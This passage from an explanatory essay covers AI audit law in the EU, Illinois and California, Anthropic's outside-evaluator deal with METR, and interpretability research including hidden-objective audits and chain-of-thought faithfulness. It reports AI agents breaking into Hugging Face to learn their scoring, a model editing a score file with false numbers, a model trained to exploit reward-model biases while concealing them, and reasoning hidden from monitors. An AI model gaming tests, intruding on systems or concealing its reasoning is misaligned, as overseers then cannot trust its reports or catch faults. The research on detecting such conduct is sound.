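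If the paperwork isn't enough, Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and to request access to the model, including its source code. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026. Experts appointed by a public authority have less reason to please the developer than experts the developer hires.

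Knowledge can also get lost when one organization turns another's system into something new. If a hospital adapts a general chatbot to sort emergency patients, for example, Article 25 makes the hospital the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. The European Union's amendment requires the original developer to tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes, and to give it documents and access for testing. But this doesn't apply if the developer clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A hospital that does so anyway has a provider's duties but no right to the information it needs to fulfil them.

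### What the Omnibus changed

The EU justified the delay partly by noting that the technical standards and national supervisors were late. The table shows when the main duties apply after the amendment.

| Duty | Originally | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | February 2, 2025 | Already applies, in a weaker form |
| General-purpose models (Articles 53 and 55) | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
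| Instructions, oversight and deployers' duties (Articles 13, 14 and 26) for Annex III uses | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the Omnibus didn't suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act from the postponed duties, but it covers only high-risk systems, so people probably can't make much use of it before December 2027.

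Besides being delayed, the requirements for X-ray classifiers may also be limited. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows a new power for the Commission to limit some requirements for AI in regulated products, including provisions in Articles 13 and 14. The Commission may use this power only where another product law offers at least equivalent protection, and it has until August 2, 2027 to adopt the details. Radiologists might therefore get some of this information under medical device law instead.

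The AI literacy duty in Article 4 of the EU AI Act used to require developers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. It now requires them to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. KI-Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that they don't have to guarantee that every individual reaches a certain level of competence. The European Union's stated reasons for the change include the burden on smaller companies.

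This makes little difference for the radiologist in the long run, because Article 26 will still require competent overseers. It matters more for someone who uses an ordinary chatbot at work. Article 26 doesn't require a competent overseer for that chatbot, so Article 4 was the main rule requiring anyone in the office to understand the chatbot's limits.

### Audits in Illinois and California

In the United States, Illinois has passed a law that gives much of the checking to private auditors. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York already had laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced models, but neither law requires independent audits (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

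The Illinois audit concerns a developer's safety framework. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarizes the framework as a published, annually updated document that covers matters such as how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a frontier developer that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks compliance with the law's framework requirements, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

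So the developer chooses the auditor and presumably pays for the audit. A summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft lists some safeguards. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the public gets a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive them. A first violation of the law can cost a developer up to $1 million, and each later one up to $3 million. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that federal rules at least as strict could replace the state's requirements, including the audit.

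California has focused on the auditors, with two laws that its governor signed on September 9, 2026. Under SB 813, a state agency has until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which must have shown that they can assess an AI system's risks. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) doesn't require developers to hire one. But if someone sues over harm that an AI system caused, an audit of that system to a recognized standard is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. That gives developers a reason to pay for audits voluntarily. They may pay market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

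The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may audit the internal controls and processes that an AI system needs to comply with state law. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), they may not judge their own work or seek a job with the audited company during the audit. They also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for that company with significant responsibility for the matter under review. The audit team as a whole must have the expertise the audit requires. Anyone can report misconduct to the agency.

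AB 1405 also requires each audit report to list anything within the audit's scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any important gaps in the evidence or access she had. This may be the most useful part of the report for someone deciding how much to trust an approval, because it helps show which faults the auditor could have missed. However, the law requires the auditor to give the report to the audited company, and a hospital or patient benefits only if someone passes it on.

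### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

These laws have not yet taken effect, but two frontier developers have promised outsiders more access than a typical auditor gets. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would match the commitment.

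Anthropic announced its first arrangement on October 15, with the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff may share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. The METR employees do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture.

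Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* attributes the last restriction to Anthropic's fear of leaks, since the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details after an internal review if there is a strong enough reason. An evaluator can test a model's behavior without knowing its architecture, but the architecture may affect how much of the model's reasoning appears as readable text, which matters for monitoring it. According to CNA, a person familiar with the companies' dealings with evaluators told Reuters that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks.

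METR may publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories it defined in advance. METR can state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. This is better for readers than a silent deletion because they learn whether METR objected. Days before the announcement, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

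Money seems to be a smaller problem here than in ordinary audits. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR accepts no funding from AI companies and depends on individuals, charities and public bodies. But companies can help in other ways. The Next Web reports that when METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it used about $400,000 worth of access to an OpenAI model, which OpenAI provided for free. This was not a fee, but the inquiry into OpenAI still relied on a large contribution from the company. The model also belonged to the same family as one that took part in the attack, so it might have shared some of that model's blind spots.

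Anthropic also chose its evaluator, METR. It compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, though Clubic notes that the company concedes the comparison is imperfect. Banks can't choose their examiners or send them away, whereas METR's access depends on an agreement with Anthropic. This dependence gives METR some reason to avoid a serious quarrel with the company, even if no money changes hands.

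Anthropic has three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is so far the only one in the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest, where evaluators conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic also plans to use Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together. Faculty would therefore be evaluating a major business partner of its parent company, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own condition that evaluators be financially independent of Anthropic.

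OpenAI had not presented a plan of its own by October 19. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed terms that could apply to any developer: private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access. Private interviews could be especially valuable because an employee may be reluctant to describe a fault while her manager is in the room.

### The White House accord

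Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed an accord with President Trump on September 29, 2026. The Associated Press described it as covering internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no one can enforce it in court.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes the agreement only as one to conduct independent evaluations. That description would fit either an auditor with METR's access or a firm that the company picks, pays and shows a prepared set of documents. A hospital choosing between two chatbots would therefore learn little from knowing that both companies had signed. It would need to know who appoints each auditor, what the auditor can see and whether the auditor can publish a bad result.

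### Do audits certify anything more than procedure?

Critics of auditing argue that an auditor can confirm that a company followed its procedures without finding out whether its system is any good. The Illinois audit is open to this objection because it checks compliance with rules about a safety framework. So are audits in California, where registered auditors will assess internal controls and processes.

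A hospital's framework might promise to test its X-ray classifier on 1,000 images every three months. The auditor confirms from the records that the team ran every test on time and that the right person signed each result. But if all the images came from the hospitals that supplied the training data, the hospital passes its audit even though the classifier may still rely on the hospital code. The audit shows that the hospital follows its own plan, but not whether the classifier can find pneumonia, which is what patients rely on it to do.

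People who do this kind of work reply that it depends on what the auditor can see. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Darin Fredde of the security company Ridge Security compares it to homework, where a reviewer who sees how someone reached an answer is more likely to notice what they overlooked than one who sees only the answer. An auditor with that kind of access could ask where the 1,000 images came from. Anthropic's conditions for outside evaluators also include the expertise to recognize when an evaluation fails, for example because a model is only pretending to share its developer's aims.

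METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in supports this reply. In its August 2026 report, METR went beyond checking whether OpenAI had followed its rules. It examined the agents' messages and concluded that they seemed mainly to want to find out how their evaluation would be scored, rather than to steal the answers. This partly explains the system's behavior, and a compliance audit would probably not have revealed it. The reply therefore works well for investigations with deep access, but it is weaker for an audit that compares a company's conduct with its own framework, unless the law also lets the auditor judge whether the framework is adequate.

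Access also creates a problem because there is so much material to review. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, another security company, argues in the same article that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents and still leave some unread. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security is more enthusiastic and hopes the arrangement becomes standard, but he doesn't address the size of the team.

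What evaluators find may depend as much on whether staff feel free to talk to them as on how many documents they can open. Suppose a company has 500 internal incident reports, five of which reveal a serious fault, and the evaluators have time to read 50. If they choose at random, they have about a 41% chance of seeing at least one of the five. If employees first point them to 100 suspicious reports that include all five, and they read 50 of those at random, the chance rises to about 97%. The private interviews METR has requested would help staff speak freely, as would the whistleblower protections in the Illinois law.

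However, giving METR the same access as an employee won't reveal why a model behaves in a certain way if Anthropic's own researchers can't explain it.

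## How much do developers understand about their own models?

Anthropic's researchers can look up every number inside Claude, and they chose how to build the network and what text to train it on. Yet *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes Amodei, the head of the company, as writing in April 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Nobody decides what each part of a trained network does, in the way that engineers decide what each part of a bridge is for, so developers can build a network without understanding how it works.

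### What developers choose and what they have to find out

The developer of a language model decides how many layers of calculation the network has and how information passes between them. It also chooses the training text and the training objective, which is the score that training is designed to improve. In the first stage, the objective is to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The computer compares each prediction with the token that came next and slightly adjusts the network's parameters to make a better prediction more likely. After a vast number of these adjustments, the network can answer questions and write poems.

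*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), compares training a language model to evolution, which follows simple principles but produces intricate organisms. The paper states that the mechanisms behind language models' abilities are mostly unknown. Developers therefore have to discover what mechanisms a network has learned, what caused a particular output, and how the model will behave in new situations.

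Knowing how a model was built gives developers only a rough idea of how it will answer. For instance, they know that most of their training data comes from Western sources, so they could guess that a model will answer questions about Ethiopia less accurately than questions about the United States. But someone had to test models to find out how large the gap was. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review published in February 2026, cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopian culture.

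Developers also don't always check their own training data. The report notes that many models may have been trained on the questions researchers later use to test them, and that most developers don't track or disclose this. A developer that has the training data could find out by searching it for the test questions, which would require no new science.

Other gaps are harder to close. According to the report, as quoted in Computer Weekly, how and why models gain new abilities and behave in certain ways is "often difficult to predict, even for developers". A model's abilities can change even after training, because some models do better on hard problems when given more computing time to answer.

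### Three levels of transparency

Developers know a lot about their models, so saying they "don't understand" them is too vague to be useful. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2020) distinguishes three things that even skilled programmers may not know about a program. Functional transparency means knowing the program's algorithm, the high-level rules it uses to turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency means knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data.

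A person can have one of these without the others. Cosmologists, for example, knew what two standard software packages were supposed to calculate, but didn't know the code had errors until some of them compared the packages' results. Run transparency matters for telescopes carried by balloons, where cosmic rays can corrupt the stored data. A scientist could read the whole program without finding this fault, because the program is correct.

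Creel argues that developers of a deep neural network lack functional transparency because they know the training algorithm but not how the algorithm the network learns produces its results. The table applies her three levels of transparency to the developer of a large model.

| Level | What the developer can look up | What it has to discover |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The learning procedure and the training objective | The rules that the trained network follows |
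| Structural | The code, the layers and the value of every parameter | What particular groups of parameters contribute |
| Run | The input, the hardware and the result of every calculation, if someone records or repeats the run | Which of those results made a difference to the output |

Humphreys emphasized the speed of computations, but Creel replies that people can examine a calculation after it has finished. The number of steps is a bigger problem, since checking a billion of them at one per second would take about 32 years. Even a person who had checked them all might not know how they combined to produce the result, or how much each contributed.

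Developers don't always need all three levels. Creel discusses software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, partly from the number of previous arrests. If police are more likely to arrest people of one race for the same crime, the predictions will be biased. Someone who knew where the data came from could find this fault, which nobody could find by studying the algorithm or the code. Similarly, the developer of the X-ray classifier could discover the hospital code in the corner by looking through the training images, without understanding what the network does with it.

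### How researchers trace an output

Interpretability research addresses the right-hand column of the table by trying to explain a model's behavior from its internal workings. Studying a network's neurons, its basic units of calculation, one at a time usually fails because a single neuron tends to play a part in many unrelated tasks. Researchers think this happens partly because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons.

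They therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or rhyming words. Lindsey and colleagues used features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. Their method, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing*, has six main steps:

1. Train a second network, the replacement model, to imitate parts of the original using features, only a few of which are active at a time. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
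2. Give the features names by looking at the texts that activate them.
3. Run one prompt through the replacement model and add corrections wherever it differs from the original. Nobody can interpret these corrections, but they show how much the features leave out.
4. Calculate how strongly each active feature affects the others and the output. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram that may have millions of connections even for a short prompt.
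5. Remove the parts that matter least and group similar features together by hand.
6. Go back to the original model, suppress or add some of the features, and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

Lindsey and colleagues illustrate the method with an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Claude completes with "Austin". Claude might have identified the state as Texas and then found its capital, or it might have learned an association between Dallas and Austin. The graph contained both a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so both explanations were partly right.

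The researchers then tested the path through Texas. When they suppressed the features for Dallas, the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features that prompt it to name a capital, it completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. Finally, they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

These tests are essential because the graph describes the replacement model, which may work differently from the original. In a smaller model that Ameisen and colleagues studied, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in only 50% of cases, though they had left out the easiest cases. The corrections make the outputs match exactly on a given prompt, but they don't guarantee that the two models reach them in the same way. If a change to the original model has the effect the graph predicts,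 that is much better evidence for the explanation.

### How often tracing works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, which they call a biased sample, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Current tracing methods are more useful to developers who study a model in general than to people who want to contest a decision. Suppose each prompt has a 25% chance of yielding an insight, independently of the others. A developer who wants to learn something about how a model does arithmetic can trace ten prompts and has about a 94% chance of understanding at least one. But a patient who wants to know why a chatbot gave her a particular piece of advice needs an explanation of that one output, and she has only a 25% chance of getting it.

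The explanations also become simpler at every step. According to Ameisen and colleagues, removing the less important parts of a graph typically leaves a tenth of its nodes while reducing how much of the behavior it explains by only 20%. Even so, the remaining graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. The diagrams most readers see are much simpler, because the researchers have grouped the features and chosen which paths to show.

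Language models use a mechanism called attention to move information from one place in a text to another. The graphs show what information moved, but not why the model moved it. In the Dallas example, the researchers can see information about Dallas reaching the end of the sentence, but they cannot say why the model retrieved it.

### Reading words from inside a model

A more recent method is faster but less detailed. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly.

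At every layer, a language model's internal state is a long list of numbers. The researchers calculated how small changes to this list would alter the list at the final layer, from which the model produces its next token. They did this for the current position in the text and for later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. If *h* stands for the list at a given layer and *h*<sub>final</sub> for the list at the final layer, the average table for that layer is:

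*J* = average of ∂*h*<sub>final</sub> / ∂*h*

To read a new internal state, they multiply it by *J* and apply the model's own last step, which turns numbers into scores for tokens. The scores rank the words that this state tends to make the model produce, now or later. The averaging picks out what a state generally makes the model likely to write, rather than what it happens to write in one text.

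In one example, a user said they had taken Tylenol and felt no pain. When the dose was a standard 1,000 milligrams, the words near the top of the list included "safe". When it was 8,000 milligrams, a dangerous overdose, they included "dangerous" and "WARNING". These words appeared before the model began to reply.

A list of words might only reflect a decision that the model makes elsewhere, so the researchers also changed the internal states. In one example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appeared on the list even though it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. The experiment supports the claim that such patterns help determine what Claude writes, which is more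 modest than Anthropic's description of them as Claude's thoughts.

The lens has also helped Anthropic examine a model before release. In one test, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the file containing the score instead. "Manipulation" appeared on the list while the model was typing the false numbers. A person could have found the edit by checking the file, but the word is evidence that the model didn't make it by mistake.

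Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the lens. It finds only concepts that the model can express in a single token, so "prompt injection", a kind of attack on a chatbot, shows up as two separate words. It doesn't show how concepts relate to each other, so a list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to many lines of reasoning. Some lists make no sense to the researchers, and those from roughly the first third of the network are mostly unreadable. The researchers also don't know what causes a concept to appear on the list.

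A more serious limit is that much of what a model does doesn't appear on these lists. Anthropic reports that the patterns the lens finds make up less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity. In one experiment, researchers showed Claude a Spanish text and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked Claude to name the language, it answered French, but when they asked it to continue the text, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model practiced writing Spanish so much in training that the skill doesn't depend on the pattern.

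Harmful behavior could become just as automatic if training reinforced it enough. This is one reason Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring a model with the lens is sufficient. If the lens shows "fraud", a developer has a reason to investigate, but a list without alarming words is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's researchers studying Anthropic's models. The company invited comments from outside experts, including Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He replicated some of the findings on a model whose parameters are public. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model. Outsiders can't do the same with Claude unless Anthropic gives them access to its internals.

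### Looking for a hidden objective

It is hard to judge whether a method finds what matters in a model if nobody knows what there is to find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a model to have an objective they had chosen and used it to test auditing techniques. They asked whether teams could discover the objective with black-box access, which only lets auditors send prompts and read the answers, or with white-box access, which also lets them examine the model's internals.

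The objective concerned reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues gave the model texts about a fictional study that found reward models have certain biases, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases and penalized it for mentioning them. The model also began to exploit biases it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting. For example, it often ended a poem with an extra verse about the poem itself. This suggests that it had learned a general strategy of pleasing reward models, not just a list of habits.

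The design lets us work out how each kind of access might help. An auditor with black-box access could ask for the best soup ingredient and get the answer "chocolate". After enough odd answers, she might suspect a connection, but asking the model would probably not help, since its training discouraged it from telling her. If she had permission to search the training data, she might find the fictional study and see at once what the odd answers had in common, without any interpretability research.

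Access to the internals provides another kind of evidence. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature in this model that represented the biases of reward models. They tested it on 100 short questions and statements. The feature was active for all 100, whatever the subject, when they presented the texts as a conversation with an AI assistant, but for only one, a request to write a poem, when they removed that format.

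Suppressing this feature and several related ones made two of the biases in the fictional study less frequent in one conversation about law schools. The share of samples in which the model ended its answer by telling the user to call the emergency services fell from 42% to 6%, and the share in which it ended by encouraging the user to vote fell from 56% to 0%.

Suppressing the features changed the model's answer about soup from "chocolate" to "vegetables", but the graph also showed stronger paths to "chocolate" from features for ordinary cooking. Training seems to have given the model both the hidden objective and a direct habit of recommending chocolate. An auditor who discovered the objective could therefore explain only part of why the model recommended chocolate.

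Gurnee and colleagues later applied their lens to the same model. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words even when the prompt was a simple multiplication. Neither word ever appeared in a version of the model without the hidden objective. The logit lens, an older and simpler method, found neither word.

Both groups of researchers knew the objective before they looked for it. An auditor who didn't know it would have to recognize that "reward" and "bias" mattered on a list that also included ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant". The results show that the model's internals contain signs of the objective, but not how often such an auditor would recognize them, which a hospital or regulator relying on her would need to know.

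### What written reasoning leaves out

Reading a model's chain of thought is an easier way to find out what it is doing. Developers can have people or programs monitor this text for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a task. But monitoring works only if the text reflects how the model reached its answer, and interpretability can help show when it doesn't.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. The prompt added that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Claude's text gave the cosine as 0.8, as if it had calculated it. The attribution graph showed that the model had instead worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8.

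When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, Claude's reasoning consistently ended at the new one. But on a much easier problem, which required the square root of 64, Claude always got 8, whatever the user had suggested. So a model can describe its working accurately on one problem and misleadingly on another, and the two descriptions may look equally convincing.

Any user could change the suggested answer, since this requires no access to the model's internals. The graph adds an explanation of how the model arrived at 0.8, but not of why it used the hint. The researchers also already had a good idea of what they would find, so the example doesn't show that tracing would detect misleading reasoning that nobody suspected.

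Models can also do some of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic asked Claude to copy out a sentence about a painting while silently calculating 3² − 2. The Jacobian lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". Claude's text contained only the sentence about the painting, so a monitor that read only the text would have missed the calculation. This was a very small calculation, and it doesn't show that a model could carry out a long, complicated plan in the same way.

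### Reconstructing what went wrong

After an incident, investigators can often learn a lot without explaining the mechanism behind a model's behavior. METR, for example, could use the messages of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face to suggest a purpose for the agents' actions. The messages recorded what happened on one occasion, so they gave METR some of what Creel calls run transparency.

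Messages between agents may be better evidence than a chain of thought. If one agent acts on another's message, the message helped cause the action, whereas a chain of thought may have no such effect, as the cosine example shows. But messages can still leave out something that influenced the agents, and they can't show us why training produced models that would break into another company's systems to learn about a test.

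The same distinction applies in a hospital. If a classifier misses a patient's pneumonia, its logs might show that the hospital had installed a new version the day before and that the score for her X-ray was just below the threshold for an alarm. The validation team could then run the X-ray through the old version. If that raises the alarm, the hospital has good reason to suspect the update and can stop using the new version, even if the developer never finds out which changed parameters were responsible. This is only possible if someone kept the X-ray, the logs and the old version.

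### When another AI supplies the explanation

No team could name 30 million features by hand, so researchers also use automated descriptions. Gurnee and colleagues have tried their lens in an auditing system where an AI agent does the investigating. Some methods produce whole sentences about a model's internal state. Researchers can insert the state into a prompt and have the model itself describe it, or train another model to answer questions about it.

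A third approach uses two networks. One turns the model's internal state into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the state from the description alone. If the reconstruction is close to the original, the description must have contained much of the relevant information. It could still include a false sentence that the second network had learned to ignore.

Gurnee and colleagues warn that methods of this kind carry a greater risk of confabulation, meaning descriptions that sound plausible but have no basis in the model's activity. Their own lens can produce only a list of words, so it is less informative but also less prone to confabulation.

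Suppose a second AI tells a radiologist that the X-ray classifier gave a high score because of a white patch in the left lung. She understands the explanation and knows why a white patch could indicate pneumonia. But she understands the classifier only if the explanation is true, and she can't tell whether it is by reading it. Until someone checks the explanation, her trust in the classifier depends on another system that she doesn't understand either.

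She or the validation team can check the explanation the way Lindsey and colleagues checked their graphs. They could cover the white patch and run the image again. If the score hardly changes, the explanation is probably wrong. If it falls sharply, but covering other parts of the lung makes little difference, they have evidence for the explanation that doesn't depend on the AI that suggested it.

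This isn't possible for millions of descriptions, but a developer could test a random sample. If 30 out of 200 were wrong, the error rate across all the descriptions would probably be between 10% and 20%. The developer would then know roughly how far to trust the descriptions in general, but not which of the untested ones were wrong. Its trust in any untested description would be extrinsic, like a patient's trust in a doctor with a good record.

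A sample also has to include rare and dangerous features, because their descriptions might often be wrong even if nearly all the descriptions of ordinary features, such as those for Texas, are right. The risk is greater if the AI writing the descriptions is closely related to the model it describes, because the two may share blind spots, as with the OpenAI model that METR used to investigate OpenAI's agents. A developer could reduce the risk by having an unrelated model describe the same features and asking people to test the cases where the two descriptions disagree.

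## Does trust fail when no one fully understands the system?

Even the developers of a large model can't explain in detail how it arrived at most of its outputs. There may therefore be no one, from the user to the developer, who fully understands the system. Koskinen (2023) argues in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that this is a problem for a widely accepted account of why scientists may rely on work they can't check. She writes about scientific research, but hospitals depend on experts in much the same way.

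### Trust between scientists

None of the 99 physicists in Hardwig's example could vouch for their whole paper, so each had to trust the others. On what Koskinen calls the "necessary trust view", shared knowledge of this kind requires trust between people who can be held responsible, not mere reliance. She reports that most philosophers who study how scientists produce knowledge together accept some version of it, and she finds it convincing too.

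Her distinction between trust and reliance comes from the philosopher Annette Baier. Someone can betray our trust, but mere reliance can only end in disappointment. A nurse might be disappointed by a thermometer that gives a false reading, but a colleague who makes the reading up betrays her.

Scientists need honest colleagues because a dishonest one could fake data or steal an idea. Torsten Wilholt has argued that they also need colleagues who make acceptable value judgments. Suppose a radiologist is labelling X-rays for a study of pneumonia, and some show only a faint shadow. Medical facts alone don't settle whether it is worse to miss a case or to label a healthy patient as sick, so the other researchers have to trust her to choose sensibly. A hospital faces the same kind of choice when it decides how readily its classifier should raise an alarm. The researchers have some check on the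 radiologist because she documents her work and reviewers examine the finished paper, but then they have to trust the reviewers.

On this view, a scientist may use an instrument she doesn't understand if someone else understands it, takes responsibility for it and deserves trust. Koskinen compares this to crossing a bridge, where people trust the engineers and builders, not the bridge itself. Philosophers have also discussed whether a person can feel trust towards an object, as a climber might towards her rope, but Koskinen asks only when a scientist is justified in relying on an instrument, whatever the scientist feels about it.

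A radiologist may have what Jacovi and Miller call extrinsic trust in a classifier. In Koskinen's terms, this is only reliance. If Koskinen's argument succeeds, the radiologist has no one she can trust to answer for how the classifier works, though her reliance may still reflect its real ability.

### Koskinen's argument

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A scientist may rely on an instrument that she doesn't understand only if someone understands it, takes responsibility for it and deserves trust.
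2. An AI system can't take responsibility, so it can't be that someone.
3. Many of the AI systems that scientists use are essentially opaque, so no human fully understands how they work.
4. A person who doesn't fully understand an instrument can't take full, informed responsibility for it.
5. So when scientists rely on an essentially opaque AI system, no one meets the condition for relying on it, and the network of trust has no one at its end.

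An ordinary driver can't check whether a bridge is safe, but an engineer can explain why it holds. On Koskinen's argument, an opaque classifier is more like a bridge that has carried every test load although no engineer can explain why it holds.

Value judgments make the problem worse. A developer chooses the score at which a pneumonia classifier raises an alarm, but training determines which faint shadows score high. No one chose which shadows those would be, so no one can defend the result the way the radiologist could defend her labels.

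Koskinen concludes that philosophers have no account that fits both the way scientists now work and the reasons for thinking that science requires trust. She doesn't conclude that scientists should stop using AI. She argues that until recently, when scientists depended on something they couldn't check, it was either a person or an instrument that some person understood, so philosophers didn't need to ask what would happen if this changed. She considers computational reliabilism, which bases reliance on testing, but objects that it leaves out responsibility.

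Koskinen's argument is also limited to cases where the AI's output is itself the justification, as when a clinic without a radiologist sends a patient home because a classifier found nothing in the X-ray. Eamon Duede argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) that opacity often doesn't matter when scientists use AI only to find ideas and then justify them by other means, and Koskinen agrees. If the classifier draws a radiologist's attention to an X-ray and she then finds pneumonia herself, what she sees justifies the diagnosis.

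### Could a scientist and an AI form one agent?

Perhaps the scientist and the AI could count as a single agent, with the human responsible for the whole. Koskinen considers three accounts of how people and their instruments produce knowledge together.

The Hubble Space Telescope produces knowledge together with many other instruments and a large staff. Ronald Giere held that only the people in this system are agents, because only they deserve praise or blame. This fits the necessary trust view. But it assumes that someone has the job of understanding each instrument, and no one can understand an essentially opaque AI.

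Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard accept that a person and a tool can form an "extended" agent, provided the person is in a position to respond if something goes wrong. Koskinen replies that a scientist will probably notice if an image classifier labels a seagull as a toaster, but may miss an equally serious mistake that is less obvious.

Andy Clark drops the requirement to monitor the tool. He argues that people don't usually monitor their own memory, so they needn't monitor a tool that has truly become part of their mind. This account comes closest to allowing for opaque AI, but Koskinen finds it hard to combine with the necessary trust view. Even Clark expects people to take care while learning to use a new tool. A scientist who has grown used to an ordinary instrument can later step back and explain how it works, or ask its developer to, but neither the scientist nor the developer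 could ever explain how an opaque AI works.

Clark and David Chalmers also require that a person accept a tool's information more or less automatically, whereas computer scientists keep testing their AI systems for faults. Researchers are also more careful with memory than people are in daily life. Historians, for example, know how often memory fails and question recollections before accepting them as evidence.

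Treating the radiologist and the classifier as one agent would also do little to help a hospital. The radiologist would become responsible for the classifier as if it were part of her, even though she can't inspect it and some of its faults would show up only in a comparison of thousands of images. The patient would still have no one to tell her what the classifier's output was based on.

Koskinen claims that the idea needs much more work, not that every version of it has been ruled out. Palermos has since returned to a related problem, asking in *Knowledge from AI* (2025) whether systems such as ChatGPT can pass on knowledge and, if so, how people should distribute responsibility for what the systems produce.

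### Peters's reply

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, accepts that science requires trust between responsible people. He first points out that much scientific AI isn't opaque. Decision trees and other simple models often predict about as well as neural networks if the data already consist of meaningful features, such as a patient's age and temperature. Simple models are less useful for X-rays, which consist of pixels.

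His main objection is to the claim that responsibility requires full understanding. He distinguishes two things that "taking responsibility" for a system might require:

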